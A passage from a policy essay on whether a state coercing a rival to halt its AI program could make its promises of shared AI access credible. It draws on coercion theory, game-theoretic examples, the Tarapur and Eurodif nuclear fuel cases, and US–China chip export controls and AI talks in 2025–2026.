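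The estimate also assumes full access, but the target may be weakest in an area the coercer would refuse to share, such as cyberattack ability. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports on a British-American study in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tests, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A government worried about its security would still notice that the guarantee left out the skill that worried it most.

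Dennis and colleagues recorded that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude were all officially unavailable in China in January 2025, as well as in Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Syria. Chinese developers nonetheless reach American models through what SCSP calls transfer stations, relays that hide users' identities and locations. A guarantee would replace this unreliable, semi-secret supply with a legal one that hospitals and banks could build on, but it would be worth less to China than to a country with no access at all.

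Pressure makes the coercer's offer more attractive by holding the target back. If sabotage widened the gap from six and a half months to two years, the head start would be worth nearly four times as much. Dennis and colleagues worry about a related tactic, in which a leading state restricts technology that would otherwise spread through trade and then offers to relax the restrictions for concessions. The target might accept, but it would have good reason to think the coercer had created the need it was offering to meet.

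### When the coercer is behind

The discussion so far has assumed that the coercer leads in AI and so has access to offer. In the scheme that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, the saboteur may well be the state that is behind. If China sabotaged an American project to stop it from reaching superintelligence, it could hardly offer Chinese models as compensation, because they are worse than the American ones. 80,000 Hours also notes that most Chinese developers already publish their best models for anyone to download, so guaranteeing access to those models would add nothing.

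An American government whose data centers were under attack would fear that China was using safety as an excuse to overtake it, not that it would end up poor. A limit on China's own program, verified by inspections, could answer that fear. In a passage that Qian quotes, Dario Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. By Amodei's reasoning, a lead of about seven months would allow a pause of about seven months. If China verifiably stopped too, the United States could pause for much longer without losing its lead.

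China could also offer things unrelated to AI models. It refines about 90% of the world's rare-earth metals, which American manufacturers need for magnets, and it could guarantee their supply. It could open its market to American companies, or commit not to blockade Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. But some offers would defeat the purpose, such as cheap transformers and batteries, which would help American companies power more data centers. A poorer nuclear state such as North Korea would have little to offer except an end to the attacks.

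Much would depend on the form of the limit on China's AI program. If both countries agreed not to build anything more capable than today's best American model, China could keep working until it reached that ceiling, and the American lead might disappear in about seven months. If both instead froze their programs where they stood, the lead would last as long as the freeze. The United States would probably insist on the freeze. But China would have little reason to sabotage its rival if the result was permanent second place, unless it feared superintelligence more than it minded being behind.

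## Would a coerced state believe the promise?

Most of the offers in the previous section require the target to halt its program first. The access, money or restraint then arrives over many years from a government that was recently sabotaging it. A target could refuse terms it considers generous because it doubts that the coercer will keep its word.

### Why stronger threats make weaker promises

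Powerful states often fail at coercion. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, cite a review of 15 prominent American attempts, which found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. Few targets can have doubted American military strength, so something else must explain most failures.

Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that targets often expect punishment whether or not they comply. The steps that make a threat believable can also make it look unconditional, which he calls the assurance dilemma. A government may show it is serious by passing sanctions laws or arming the target's neighbours. But its legislature may later refuse to repeal the sanctions, and a neighbour may attack for reasons of its own. Similarly, hackers who plant hidden code in a rival's data centres prove they can do harm, but the code will still be there after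 the rival complies.

Cebul and colleagues give two examples from American wars. In October 1950, American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. According to the political scientist Thomas Christensen, this convinced Mao Zedong that the United States was an aggressor, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint. In 2002 and 2003, the Bush administration demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but would not promise that he could stay in power if he did. His minister Tariq Aziz had earlier complained to UN inspectors that Iraq could go from 20% to 70% compliance and be treated as if it had done nothing.

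Pauly studied nuclear disputes with South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and his remedies aim to make punishment depend on what the target does. The coercer must therefore control the punishment, which may mean restraining an ally that wants to attack anyway or settling in advance how its own legislature will lift sanctions. It also has to keep its demand separate from its other grievances, as the United States did when it accepted that Gaddafi could stay in power. Aziz's complaint suggests that the coercer should reward partial compliance too, so that the target soon sees that complying reduces the pressure. A state coercing a rival's AI program could disclose and remove its hidden code from each data center once inspectors confirm that the site is complying.

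A harder problem, which Schelling identified, is that a coercer who orders someone to move back a mile must also promise not to demand a second. He thought this promise was hard to make believable without a long record of keeping one's word. Cebul and colleagues suggest that the problem may be worst when later demands would resemble the present one, because giving in once shows how the target might respond next time. AI limits fit this description, since a coercer that has secured a cap on training runs could easily ask for a lower one.

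### An experiment with a fictional crisis

Cebul and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018 to test whether a record of restraint helps. Participants read a story set in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's fictional leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. Experts in the story took this to mean provocations against American forces nearby.

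The researchers randomly varied two details. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Participants also read about an earlier deal in which China and Vietnam had divided another island chain. In one version China had kept the deal for five years, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

Participants then advised the US government how to respond, on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. They also rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused and if it gave in. The table shows the average effect of each detail before the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

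| Detail in the story | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

As the assurance dilemma predicts, power made China's threat more believable and its promise less so. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and in the researchers' simulations it made participants about 13% less willing to resist.

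These effects are real but modest. Participants' ratings of the assurance typically varied by about 1.2 points, and China's good record moved them by a little over a quarter of that amount. It explained only about 2% of the differences between people.

Greater power still helped China overall, because it strengthened the threat about twice as much as it weakened the promise. But the median participant had rated the threat only as likely as not to be carried out, so it had plenty of room to become more believable. A state that has already wrecked several training runs has little room to make its threats more believable. As Cebul and colleagues point out, more power might then add little to the threat while continuing to weaken the promise.

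The participants were also members of the public, not heads of government. The researchers argue that leaders think further ahead and should therefore care at least as much about what happens after they comply, and they found similar results among the participants who most resembled policymakers. Their argument is reasonable, but all the participants were Americans advising a superpower about another country's islands. None of them had to imagine losing power or being killed, as Gaddafi was. The story also presented China's record as fact, whereas real governments argue about who broke which agreement.

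The experiment's largest gap as evidence on benefit-sharing is that China offered nothing in return for the islands. The results support building a record of restraint, but they can't show whether adding benefits would have persuaded more people to give in.

### Why a sincere promise can still fail

A record of restraint mainly reassures a target that is unsure of the coercer's intentions. In a 2006 article, "War as a Commitment Problem", Robert Powell showed that a coming shift in power can make a deal fail even when neither side has doubts about the other.

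In an invented example, two states share an income of 100 a year for ten years. Fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of the income, and the winner would take the remaining 80 a year. For now, each state has an even chance of winning.

1. Fighting would give each state an expected 40 a year, or 400 over the ten years. Sharing equally would give each 500, so both prefer to share.
2. The coercer asks the target to halt its AI program. If the target agrees, the coercer will be so far ahead after one year that it would win a fight 90% of the time.
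3. From the second year, the target could expect only 8 a year from fighting, which is 10% of 80. The coercer could therefore cut its share to 8, and the target would have no better option than to accept.
4. The target sees this coming. The most it could receive in the first year, while the two are still equal, is the whole 100. Nine years at 8 would bring its total to 172.
5. Since 172 is much less than 400, the target fights at once, although both states would have been better off sharing.

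The coercer may sincerely intend to share equally for all ten years. But it will have a reason to change its mind in the second year, and nobody will be able to stop it. A larger gift at the start cannot solve this problem, because the example already assumes the coercer gives away everything it has in the first year.

In practice, a target might "fight" by continuing its program behind better defences. This is far less drastic than starting a war, but the reasoning is the same, because the target is using its strength while it still has it.

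With the other numbers unchanged, the target should accept the deal if it would still win at least 42% of later fights, so a halt that left it nearly as strong as before would be acceptable. It should also accept if fighting would destroy more than about three quarters of the income. Nuclear weapons could easily do that much damage, so a secure arsenal makes a deal easier to reach, as in Powell's earlier model.

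A coercer's good reputation can make its promise more believable only if that reputation is very valuable to it. Cebul and colleagues note that a coercer might keep an otherwise unprofitable promise if breaking it would do enough harm to its later dealings with other states.

### Power that outgrows the penalty, and intentions that change

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply these ideas to AI. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten rivals' survival. They focus on rivals that might attack America to stop it from gaining such an advantage. Here the coercer is asking the target to stop its AI program, but it has to make the same promise of later restraint. Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with that promise.

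They call one obstacle the power shift problem. A state can make its promise more believable by arranging a penalty for breaking it, such as public disgrace or lost money. But the penalty has to exceed what even an aggressive government would gain from cheating later, and AI could make that gain enormous. If a government put up a bond worth 5% of its country's yearly income and AI then made the country ten times richer, the bond would be worth only 0.5% of the new yearly income.

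Damage to a country's reputation may be an even weaker penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States appeared to benefit. Other governments can punish a country for cheating only if they can still withhold something it wants, and a decisive advantage might leave them unable to do so.

The other difficulty is the type shift problem. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once domination becomes possible. Even a target that trusts today's president must consider the next one, as Iran found when the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. If each presidential election has an 80% chance of producing a winner who will honour a guarantee, the chance that the winners of all three elections before 2040 will honour it is only about 51%.

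Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals that are less certain of the danger. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use it for conquest. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, it sees a 12.5% risk of being conquered. A promise that halved the last probability would reduce the risk to about 6%, which might be low enough to prevent a desperate attack. The promise might also need to last only until the rival could catch up.

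This is a fair point about preventing war, but a coerced target needs more reassurance. A target that complies gives up part of its AI program and may never catch up, whereas a rival that decides not to attack America keeps its whole program. Restraint, as Patell and Guest use the term, also covers only threats to a country's survival, so the United States could keep that promise while using export controls to hold back the target's industry for decades.

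The promise would have to cover companies too, even though a government may not control them. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A target that thinks this way would blame Washington if an American company withdrew a promised model.

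### What an upfront gift can reveal

A coercer cannot prove its good intentions by giving the target something valuable at the start, because a predatory coercer can make the same gift. Patell and Guest warn that costs which only convey information "will struggle to separate restrained actors from aggressive ones", because an aggressive state may be willing to bear them and wait.

In another invented example, an honest coercer values the target's halt at 50 because it removes a dangerous program. A predatory coercer also values that removal at 50, but expects to gain a further 200 by exploiting the weakened target later. Both would give a gift costing 40, so the target cannot tell from the gift which kind of coercer it faces. Only the predatory coercer would give one costing 60. The predatory coercer would be willing to give any gift that the honest one would.

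As discussed in the first section, actually delivering AI access is evidence that the coercing state is motivated by fear rather than containment, because a state that wants its rival poor would dislike making it richer. But a state that plans to dominate its rival in ten years may be happy to enrich it until then. Early access to AI services can therefore help convince the coerced state that its rival doesn't want it poor, without easing its fear of being conquered later.

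The target can use the gift to tell an honest coercer from a predatory one only if giving it would hurt the predatory one more. A package that strengthened the target's defences against cyberattack might meet this condition, because an honest coercer would lose little by providing it, while a predatory one would make its own plans harder to carry out. But stronger defences would also make it harder for the coercer to resume sabotage if the target cheats, so even an honest coercer might hesitate to provide them.

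### How much trust would be enough?

A simple inequality combines these considerations. Some letters have different meanings here from those in the first section. Let q be the chance that the coercer keeps its promise, A the value of the promised access, and E the target's loss if the coercer exploits it after it complies. Let V be the value of the target's own program, r the chance that the program survives if the target resists, and C the cost of resisting. The target should comply if

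qA − (1 − q)E > rV − C,

which means that q has to exceed (E + rV − C)/(A + E).

The numbers in the table are invented and have no units. The first row sets A = 60, E = 100, r = 0.4, V = 100 and C = 20, and each other row changes only the values it lists.

| Case | Change | Trust needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | More than 0.75 |
| Better access | A rises to 90 | More than about 0.63 |
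| Less to lose from exploitation | E falls to 40 | More than 0.6 |
| Both improvements | A rises to 90, E falls to 40 | More than about 0.46 |
| Harsher pressure | C rises to 40 | More than 0.625 |
| Harsher pressure that also damages the program | C rises to 40, r falls to 0.2 | More than 0.5 |

In the starting case, the target must believe the coercer is more than three-in-four likely to keep its word. That is a lot of trust to expect from a government that has been under attack. Better access lowers the required probability, and so does anything that limits what the coercer could later do, such as a narrow demand that lets the target keep its military and its ordinary AI industry.

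Which of these helps more depends on how much the target already trusts the coercer. The target receives A with probability q and suffers E with probability 1 − q. If it thinks the coercer is 75% reliable, an extra unit of access is worth three times as much to it as removing a unit of possible loss. At 30%, removing the unit of loss is worth more than twice as much as adding the unit of access, and access alone would have to be worth more than 300 to win compliance. That is five times the original offer and three times the value of the target's own program.

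Promises of very large benefits therefore work poorly on the targets that most need persuading. A coercer facing deep distrust would usually do better to start by reducing what the target could lose.

The table holds trust constant, so it also seems to favour harsher pressure. Suppose a target initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the coercer will keep its promise. That is above the required 75%, so it would comply. Now suppose the coercer instead steps up its attacks, doubling the target's losses from resisting, and the target's trust falls to 60%. The requirement drops to 62.5%, but the target now refuses a deal it would have accepted under milder pressure.

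The inequality treats a promise as either kept or broken, but a coercer might keep it for eight years and then break it. It also assumes that the target can estimate q, though its spies, diplomats and generals will probably disagree about the value.

### The assurances about chip controls

American export controls on AI chips have already tested whether words alone can persuade a rival that its prosperity is not the target. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips. He wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

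Officials then tried to reassure Beijing. In April 2023, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that the United States did not design such measures to gain a competitive economic advantage or to stifle China's modernisation. A week later, Sullivan described the controls as narrow, promised a "small yard and high fence" around sensitive technology, and denied that they amounted to a technology blockade. As evidence, he could point to the record trade in goods between the two countries in 2022, worth roughly $690 billion.

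But that October the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set. The Americans saw this as closing a loophole, but to Beijing it could easily look like an escalation. When Xi Jinping met Biden a month later, he said that stifling China's technological progress was a way to contain its development and deprive its people of their right to development, according to the Chinese account. In a phone call in April 2024, he told Biden that American measures were creating risks rather than reducing them. The United States added more controls in December 2024, and the next day China banned exports to America of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

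China would probably have denounced the controls whatever it believed, because it had nothing to lose by doing so. Its spending is better evidence of what it believed. In May 2024, it set up a third state fund for its chip industry, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. China was acting as though the controls would last, but they were not the only reason for the fund, since it had been funding the industry since well before 2022.

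Yellen and Sullivan may have been sincere, but their assurances were weak because they never told China what it could do to have the controls lifted. A target given no conditions to meet reasonably concludes that the measure is permanent. Sullivan's stated aim of the largest possible lead also conflicted with China's growth in these technologies. Because the assurances came with no new benefits, their failure doesn't show whether guaranteed access would have worked better.

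### What the 2026 dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, the two governments held their first AI session under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They announced a standing dialogue later that month, when Xi visited Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. In both official texts, which appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

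Exchanging views on benefits falls far short of sharing them. Experts who spoke to Voice of America (VOA), the US government's broadcaster, for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Beijing emphasised status as well as safety. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman linked the dialogue to a relationship of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

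In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the work had begun and that he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies getting around existing controls by renting computing power in third countries.

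The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before selling advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates the limit to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data center later starts offering such access.

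China accused the United States of breaking its word. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. The Foreign Ministry called American controls "economic coercion" aimed at China's high-tech industry, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The published terms of the September agreement did not bar new chip controls, so the accusation may rest on a private understanding or on the spirit of the talks.

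Either way, the rule gave other states reason to doubt an American guarantee. The United States had restricted remote computing, one of the safest benefits for a coercer to offer, less than two months after agreeing to discuss the benefits of AI. The same part of the government was responsible for both policies. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* identifies Bessent as the lead official on relations with China and notes that his Treasury Department wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

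China's behaviour may have had little to do with the timing. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the rule to a scandal over the former Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, according to VOA. Huang had resigned after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. The House of Representatives had also added pressure by passing a bill on remote access in January. If Doshi is even partly right, this is the kind of punishment Pauly warns about, because China could not have avoided it by behaving differently.

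Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule was due to take effect. The meeting was friendly, and Trump said the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance would last only while both men were in office.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a broader account from Xinhua, in which Xi said the countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it,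 according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. In the same appearance, he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell it none (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). There is no clear public record of the separate session the two governments had planned for November.

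So far, the dialogue has produced one session during trade talks, an incident channel still in preparation and some spoken understandings. The channel could help a coercer, because the target could use it to ask whether a failed training run was an accident or an attack, and the coercer could use it to explain exactly what it wanted stopped. But neither government has promised to spare the other's AI program or to share any technology, and China has a new reason to doubt any such promise.

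### Should the offer come before, during or after a strike?

An offer made before any attack reaches the target when it trusts the coercer most. If the target accepts, the coercer doesn't have to test whether sabotage would work. But the target may think the threat is a bluff. Other states may also conclude that they can start a dangerous program and be rewarded for stopping it, a complaint critics made about the Agreed Framework with North Korea.

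A target that receives an offer during a campaign of sabotage can compare what refusing and accepting would bring. The coercer could, for example, suspend its attacks for 60 days, delivering a small part of its promise before asking for anything in return. Cyberattacks suit this approach better than bombing because the attacker can stop and restart them gradually. But the coercer would have to admit that the attacks were its own. The target might also suspect that the talks were cover for a larger attack, since Iran was bombed twice while it was negotiating.

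After a strike, the target's decision should depend only on the harm it still expects and what remains of its program. A successful strike lowers both r and V, which makes resistance less attractive. It also gives the coercer less reason to share benefits, because the strike has already achieved some of the delay those benefits were meant to secure. A target that suspects this will assign a lower q. Accepting anything from the attacker might also end its leaders' careers.

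Restraint after a victory can still be persuasive. Cebul and colleagues describe how Otto von Bismarck took no territory from Austria after defeating it, and then used treaties to convince other powers that Germany wanted no further gains. This calmed the region for a time and delayed an alliance between France and Russia, though his successors undid it. His restraint was persuasive because he could have demanded more. An AI coercer that had just disabled a rival's largest data centers would be in a similar position if it repeated the offer it had made before the attack.

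For that to work, the coercer has to make the offer early and keep its demand the same afterwards. If it demands limits on training before a strike and the closure of laboratories after it, the target will expect another demand after the next strike. The coercer can still give the target a reason to accept early by refusing to pay for the months lost to delay. Withdrawing the whole offer at the first refusal would create more urgency, but it would leave the target with nothing to gain by changing its mind after the first attack.

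## Would guaranteed access leave the target dependent?

Suppose the target believes the promise, halts its program and switches to the coercer's models. Ten years later, its banks, hospitals and ministries run on those models, and the engineers who used to build models at home have moved to other work. The coercer has kept its word, but it can now threaten to cut off models the country needs every day, and that threat may be stronger than the sabotage that produced the deal.

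### How trade becomes leverage

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, explained the mechanism in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He wanted to understand how Germany had gained so much influence over southeastern Europe in the 1930s before sending in troops.

Hirschman distinguished two ways that trade adds to a country's power. The supply effect is the strength it gains directly from imports, such as oil for its army. The influence effect comes from any government's ability to stop its citizens from trading with another country. The more the other country gains from the trade, and the longer it would need to find new partners, the more it will concede to avoid a stoppage.

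The two sides rarely depend on each other equally. In 1938 Germany took 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade in either direction. Ending that trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. Germany also paid more than world prices for Balkan crops, so exporters there had little reason to look for other customers. On Hirschman's account, a more generous offer creates more leverage. A target that receives excellent AI services at low prices has more to lose if they stop.

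Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measure this kind of leverage with modern trade data. They compare how much each of two countries relies on imports from the other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to get elsewhere. They find that when relations worsen, countries adjust their trade to build power over each other before the next dispute. This complicates the case for benefit-sharing, because a coercer that expected trouble would have a reason to offer access even if it didn't care whether the target prospered.

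In *Weaponised Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) study networks that connect many countries, rather than just pairs of countries. Users tend to join whichever service others already use, so much of the world's traffic in money and data passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") and may also be able to shut its enemies out (the "chokepoint effect").

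One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. American officials used its records to trace terrorist funding after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. A government needs suitable domestic laws as well as a hub on its territory. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could monitor much of the internet's traffic but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet.

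Their argument doesn't apply to ordinary commodities with many sellers. AI models currently fall somewhere between those commodities and the goods the argument does cover. Few companies sell frontier models, but anyone can download slightly older ones, so if a country like China were cut off, it would at first lose little more than the head start described earlier. That protection would weaken if China closed its own laboratories, because they produce many of the best downloadable models.

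### What the provider could do

Instead of suspending the service, a crude step that everyone would notice, a provider could make it worse. The target might get slower answers during a trade dispute, or a model that is weaker at chip design. Its engineers would struggle to prove this because a model's answers vary anyway.

The provider could also read what the target's citizens ask the AI. Over a few years it might see the source code of most large companies, draft government policies and the faults in the electricity grid. Farrell and Newman point out that a state can often learn more from private companies' records than from its own surveillance. Some chips can encrypt data while they process it, but the target would have to trust the country that designed the chip.

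Finally, the provider sets the rules of use. It could forbid work on weapons, which the target would probably expect, and later extend the ban to satellites or chipmaking.

The target would meanwhile become less able to manage without the service. Its AI companies would lose customers to better foreign models, and its researchers would not gain experience training large ones. The leverage this creates might grow quickly. In an invented example, foreign models add 1% to the target's income in the first year, and its own laboratories could replace them in six months, so a cut-off would cost about 0.5% of a year's income. By the eighth year, the models add 10%, and the target would need four years to rebuild what it had closed. A cut-off could then cost as much as 40% of a year's income, 80 times as much as in the first year.

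The benefits were supposed to lower s, the added chance of later subjugation in the first section's inequality, but dependence raises it. Even a coercer that never intended to dominate anyone would acquire the means to do so, and its successors would inherit them.

### Tarapur

India's experience at Tarapur shows what can happen to a written guarantee of supply. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide enriched uranium for two reactors there for 30 years. General Electric built the reactors with the help of an American loan, and India promised to run them only on American fuel. They began commercial operation in 1969.

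After India's nuclear test in 1974, Washington held up shipments while it sought assurances about how India would use American material. Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which gave countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states about two years to open all their nuclear plants to international inspection or lose American reactor fuel. India allowed inspectors into the Tarapur plant but not into several others, and argued that Congress could not rewrite a contract the two governments had signed 15 years earlier.

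In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against two fuel shipments totalling about 38 tons. President Carter approved them anyway. Congress could stop him only if both chambers objected. The House objected, 298 to 98, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow the shipments. If two senators had changed sides, the United States would have broken its guarantee, even though the president wanted to keep it.

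The dispute ended in 1982, when the Reagan administration and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. France did so until the original agreement expired in 1993, and India later bought fuel from China and Russia. The reactors kept running, although India at times operated them below capacity to make the fuel last.

India had leverage despite the contract, because it held years' worth of used fuel from Tarapur, which contained plutonium. Carter's officials worried that if America stopped supplying the reactors, India would consider itself free to extract the plutonium. Congress wanted American pressure to make India open its other plants, but India did not. The pressure convinced many Indians that they should not rely on American fuel, and India concentrated on building reactors that run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment.

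A target in AI would want both of India's protections, a reserve and a second supplier. The reserve could be a store of chips or a half-finished model that the coercer would prefer it not to use. This would worry the coercer, as Iran's store of reactor fuel worried Witkoff. A second supplier may not exist. A French company could make fuel for an American reactor, but nobody outside the United States currently sells models equal to the best American ones.

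### Eurodif

Iran tried to secure its supply of enriched uranium by owning part of the supplier. France and several partners founded the supplier, Eurodif, in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10% stake through a joint company with the French. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards the plant. In return, Iran expected to be able to buy a tenth of the plant's output.

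After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear program, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for the loan back. When it later revived the program and wanted uranium, France refused to deliver any, saying the supply contract had lapsed. The two governments argued for a decade. Under a 1991 settlement, France repaid the loan with interest, more than $1.6 billion in all. Iran kept its indirect stake but had no right to the plant's output.

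Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Their complaint is only partly fair, because Iran abandoned the contract first and had no working power reactor that could have used the fuel in the 1980s. But Iran had paid for a share of the plant and still could not get uranium from it, because the plant was in France and French officials controlled exports.

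A guarantee might similarly give the target shares in an American AI company. The shares would pay dividends and perhaps carry a vote at meetings, but they would not help the target run a model if the United States banned the service. Iran eventually got its money back, so ownership may protect the financial part of a benefit better than the supply.

### Licensed chips for China

The closest AI equivalent of these arrangements is the sale of American chips to China under licence. The United States did not ask China to halt anything in return, so the sales were not a benefit-sharing guarantee. But they show how a rival government behaves when offered a useful technology that the supplier can withdraw.

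Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 export controls banned its earlier models. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reasoning on American television that July, and it closely matches Hirschman's influence effect. He said China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

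Beijing responded quickly. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden means of tracking it or switching it off. American lawmakers had recently proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had insulted senior leaders. Nvidia's H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, after the ban was lifted.

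The United States then offered something better. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip for training models. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the official policy a month later from presuming that it would refuse a licence to judging each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main terms:

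- Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for use at home.
- The exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to adopt compliance procedures, including screening their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.
- Chips entering the United States on their way to China paid a 25% tariff.

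The presumption of refusal remained for shipments from outside the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States, where the government could tax or stop them. The terms protected American buyers and American security, but did not assure Chinese buyers that licences would continue.

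American officials defended the sales as good for the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export policy at the Commerce Department, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Egan (2025) applies a similar idea to friendlier countries in *Global Compute and National Security*, which recommends that Washington keep the most powerful computing at home and in its closest allies, while offering partners less advanced computing and useful AI applications. The applications are meant partly to reduce partners' demand for their own frontier computing. She excludes China, but a Chinese official reading her proposal would learn that American strategists see access partly as a way to discourage independence.

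China was slow to take the H200. By the time BIS published its rule, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had warned that the Chinese were rejecting the chip and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each buyer reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland.

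CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The companies clearly wanted more, since an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in October, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

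On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the previous quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). By late 2026, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing had admitted only a small part of what they could have bought.

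### What Beijing was willing to depend on

China was still willing to use some American technology. CNA relays a report that officials were prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s for training models, but wanted companies to run them on Chinese chips where possible. That is a sensible way to limit the risk of a cutoff. If supplies stop, a company that trains on foreign chips may produce its next model late, but the hospitals and factories using its current model won't be affected. A company that runs its services on foreign chips has to keep buying more as it gains customers.

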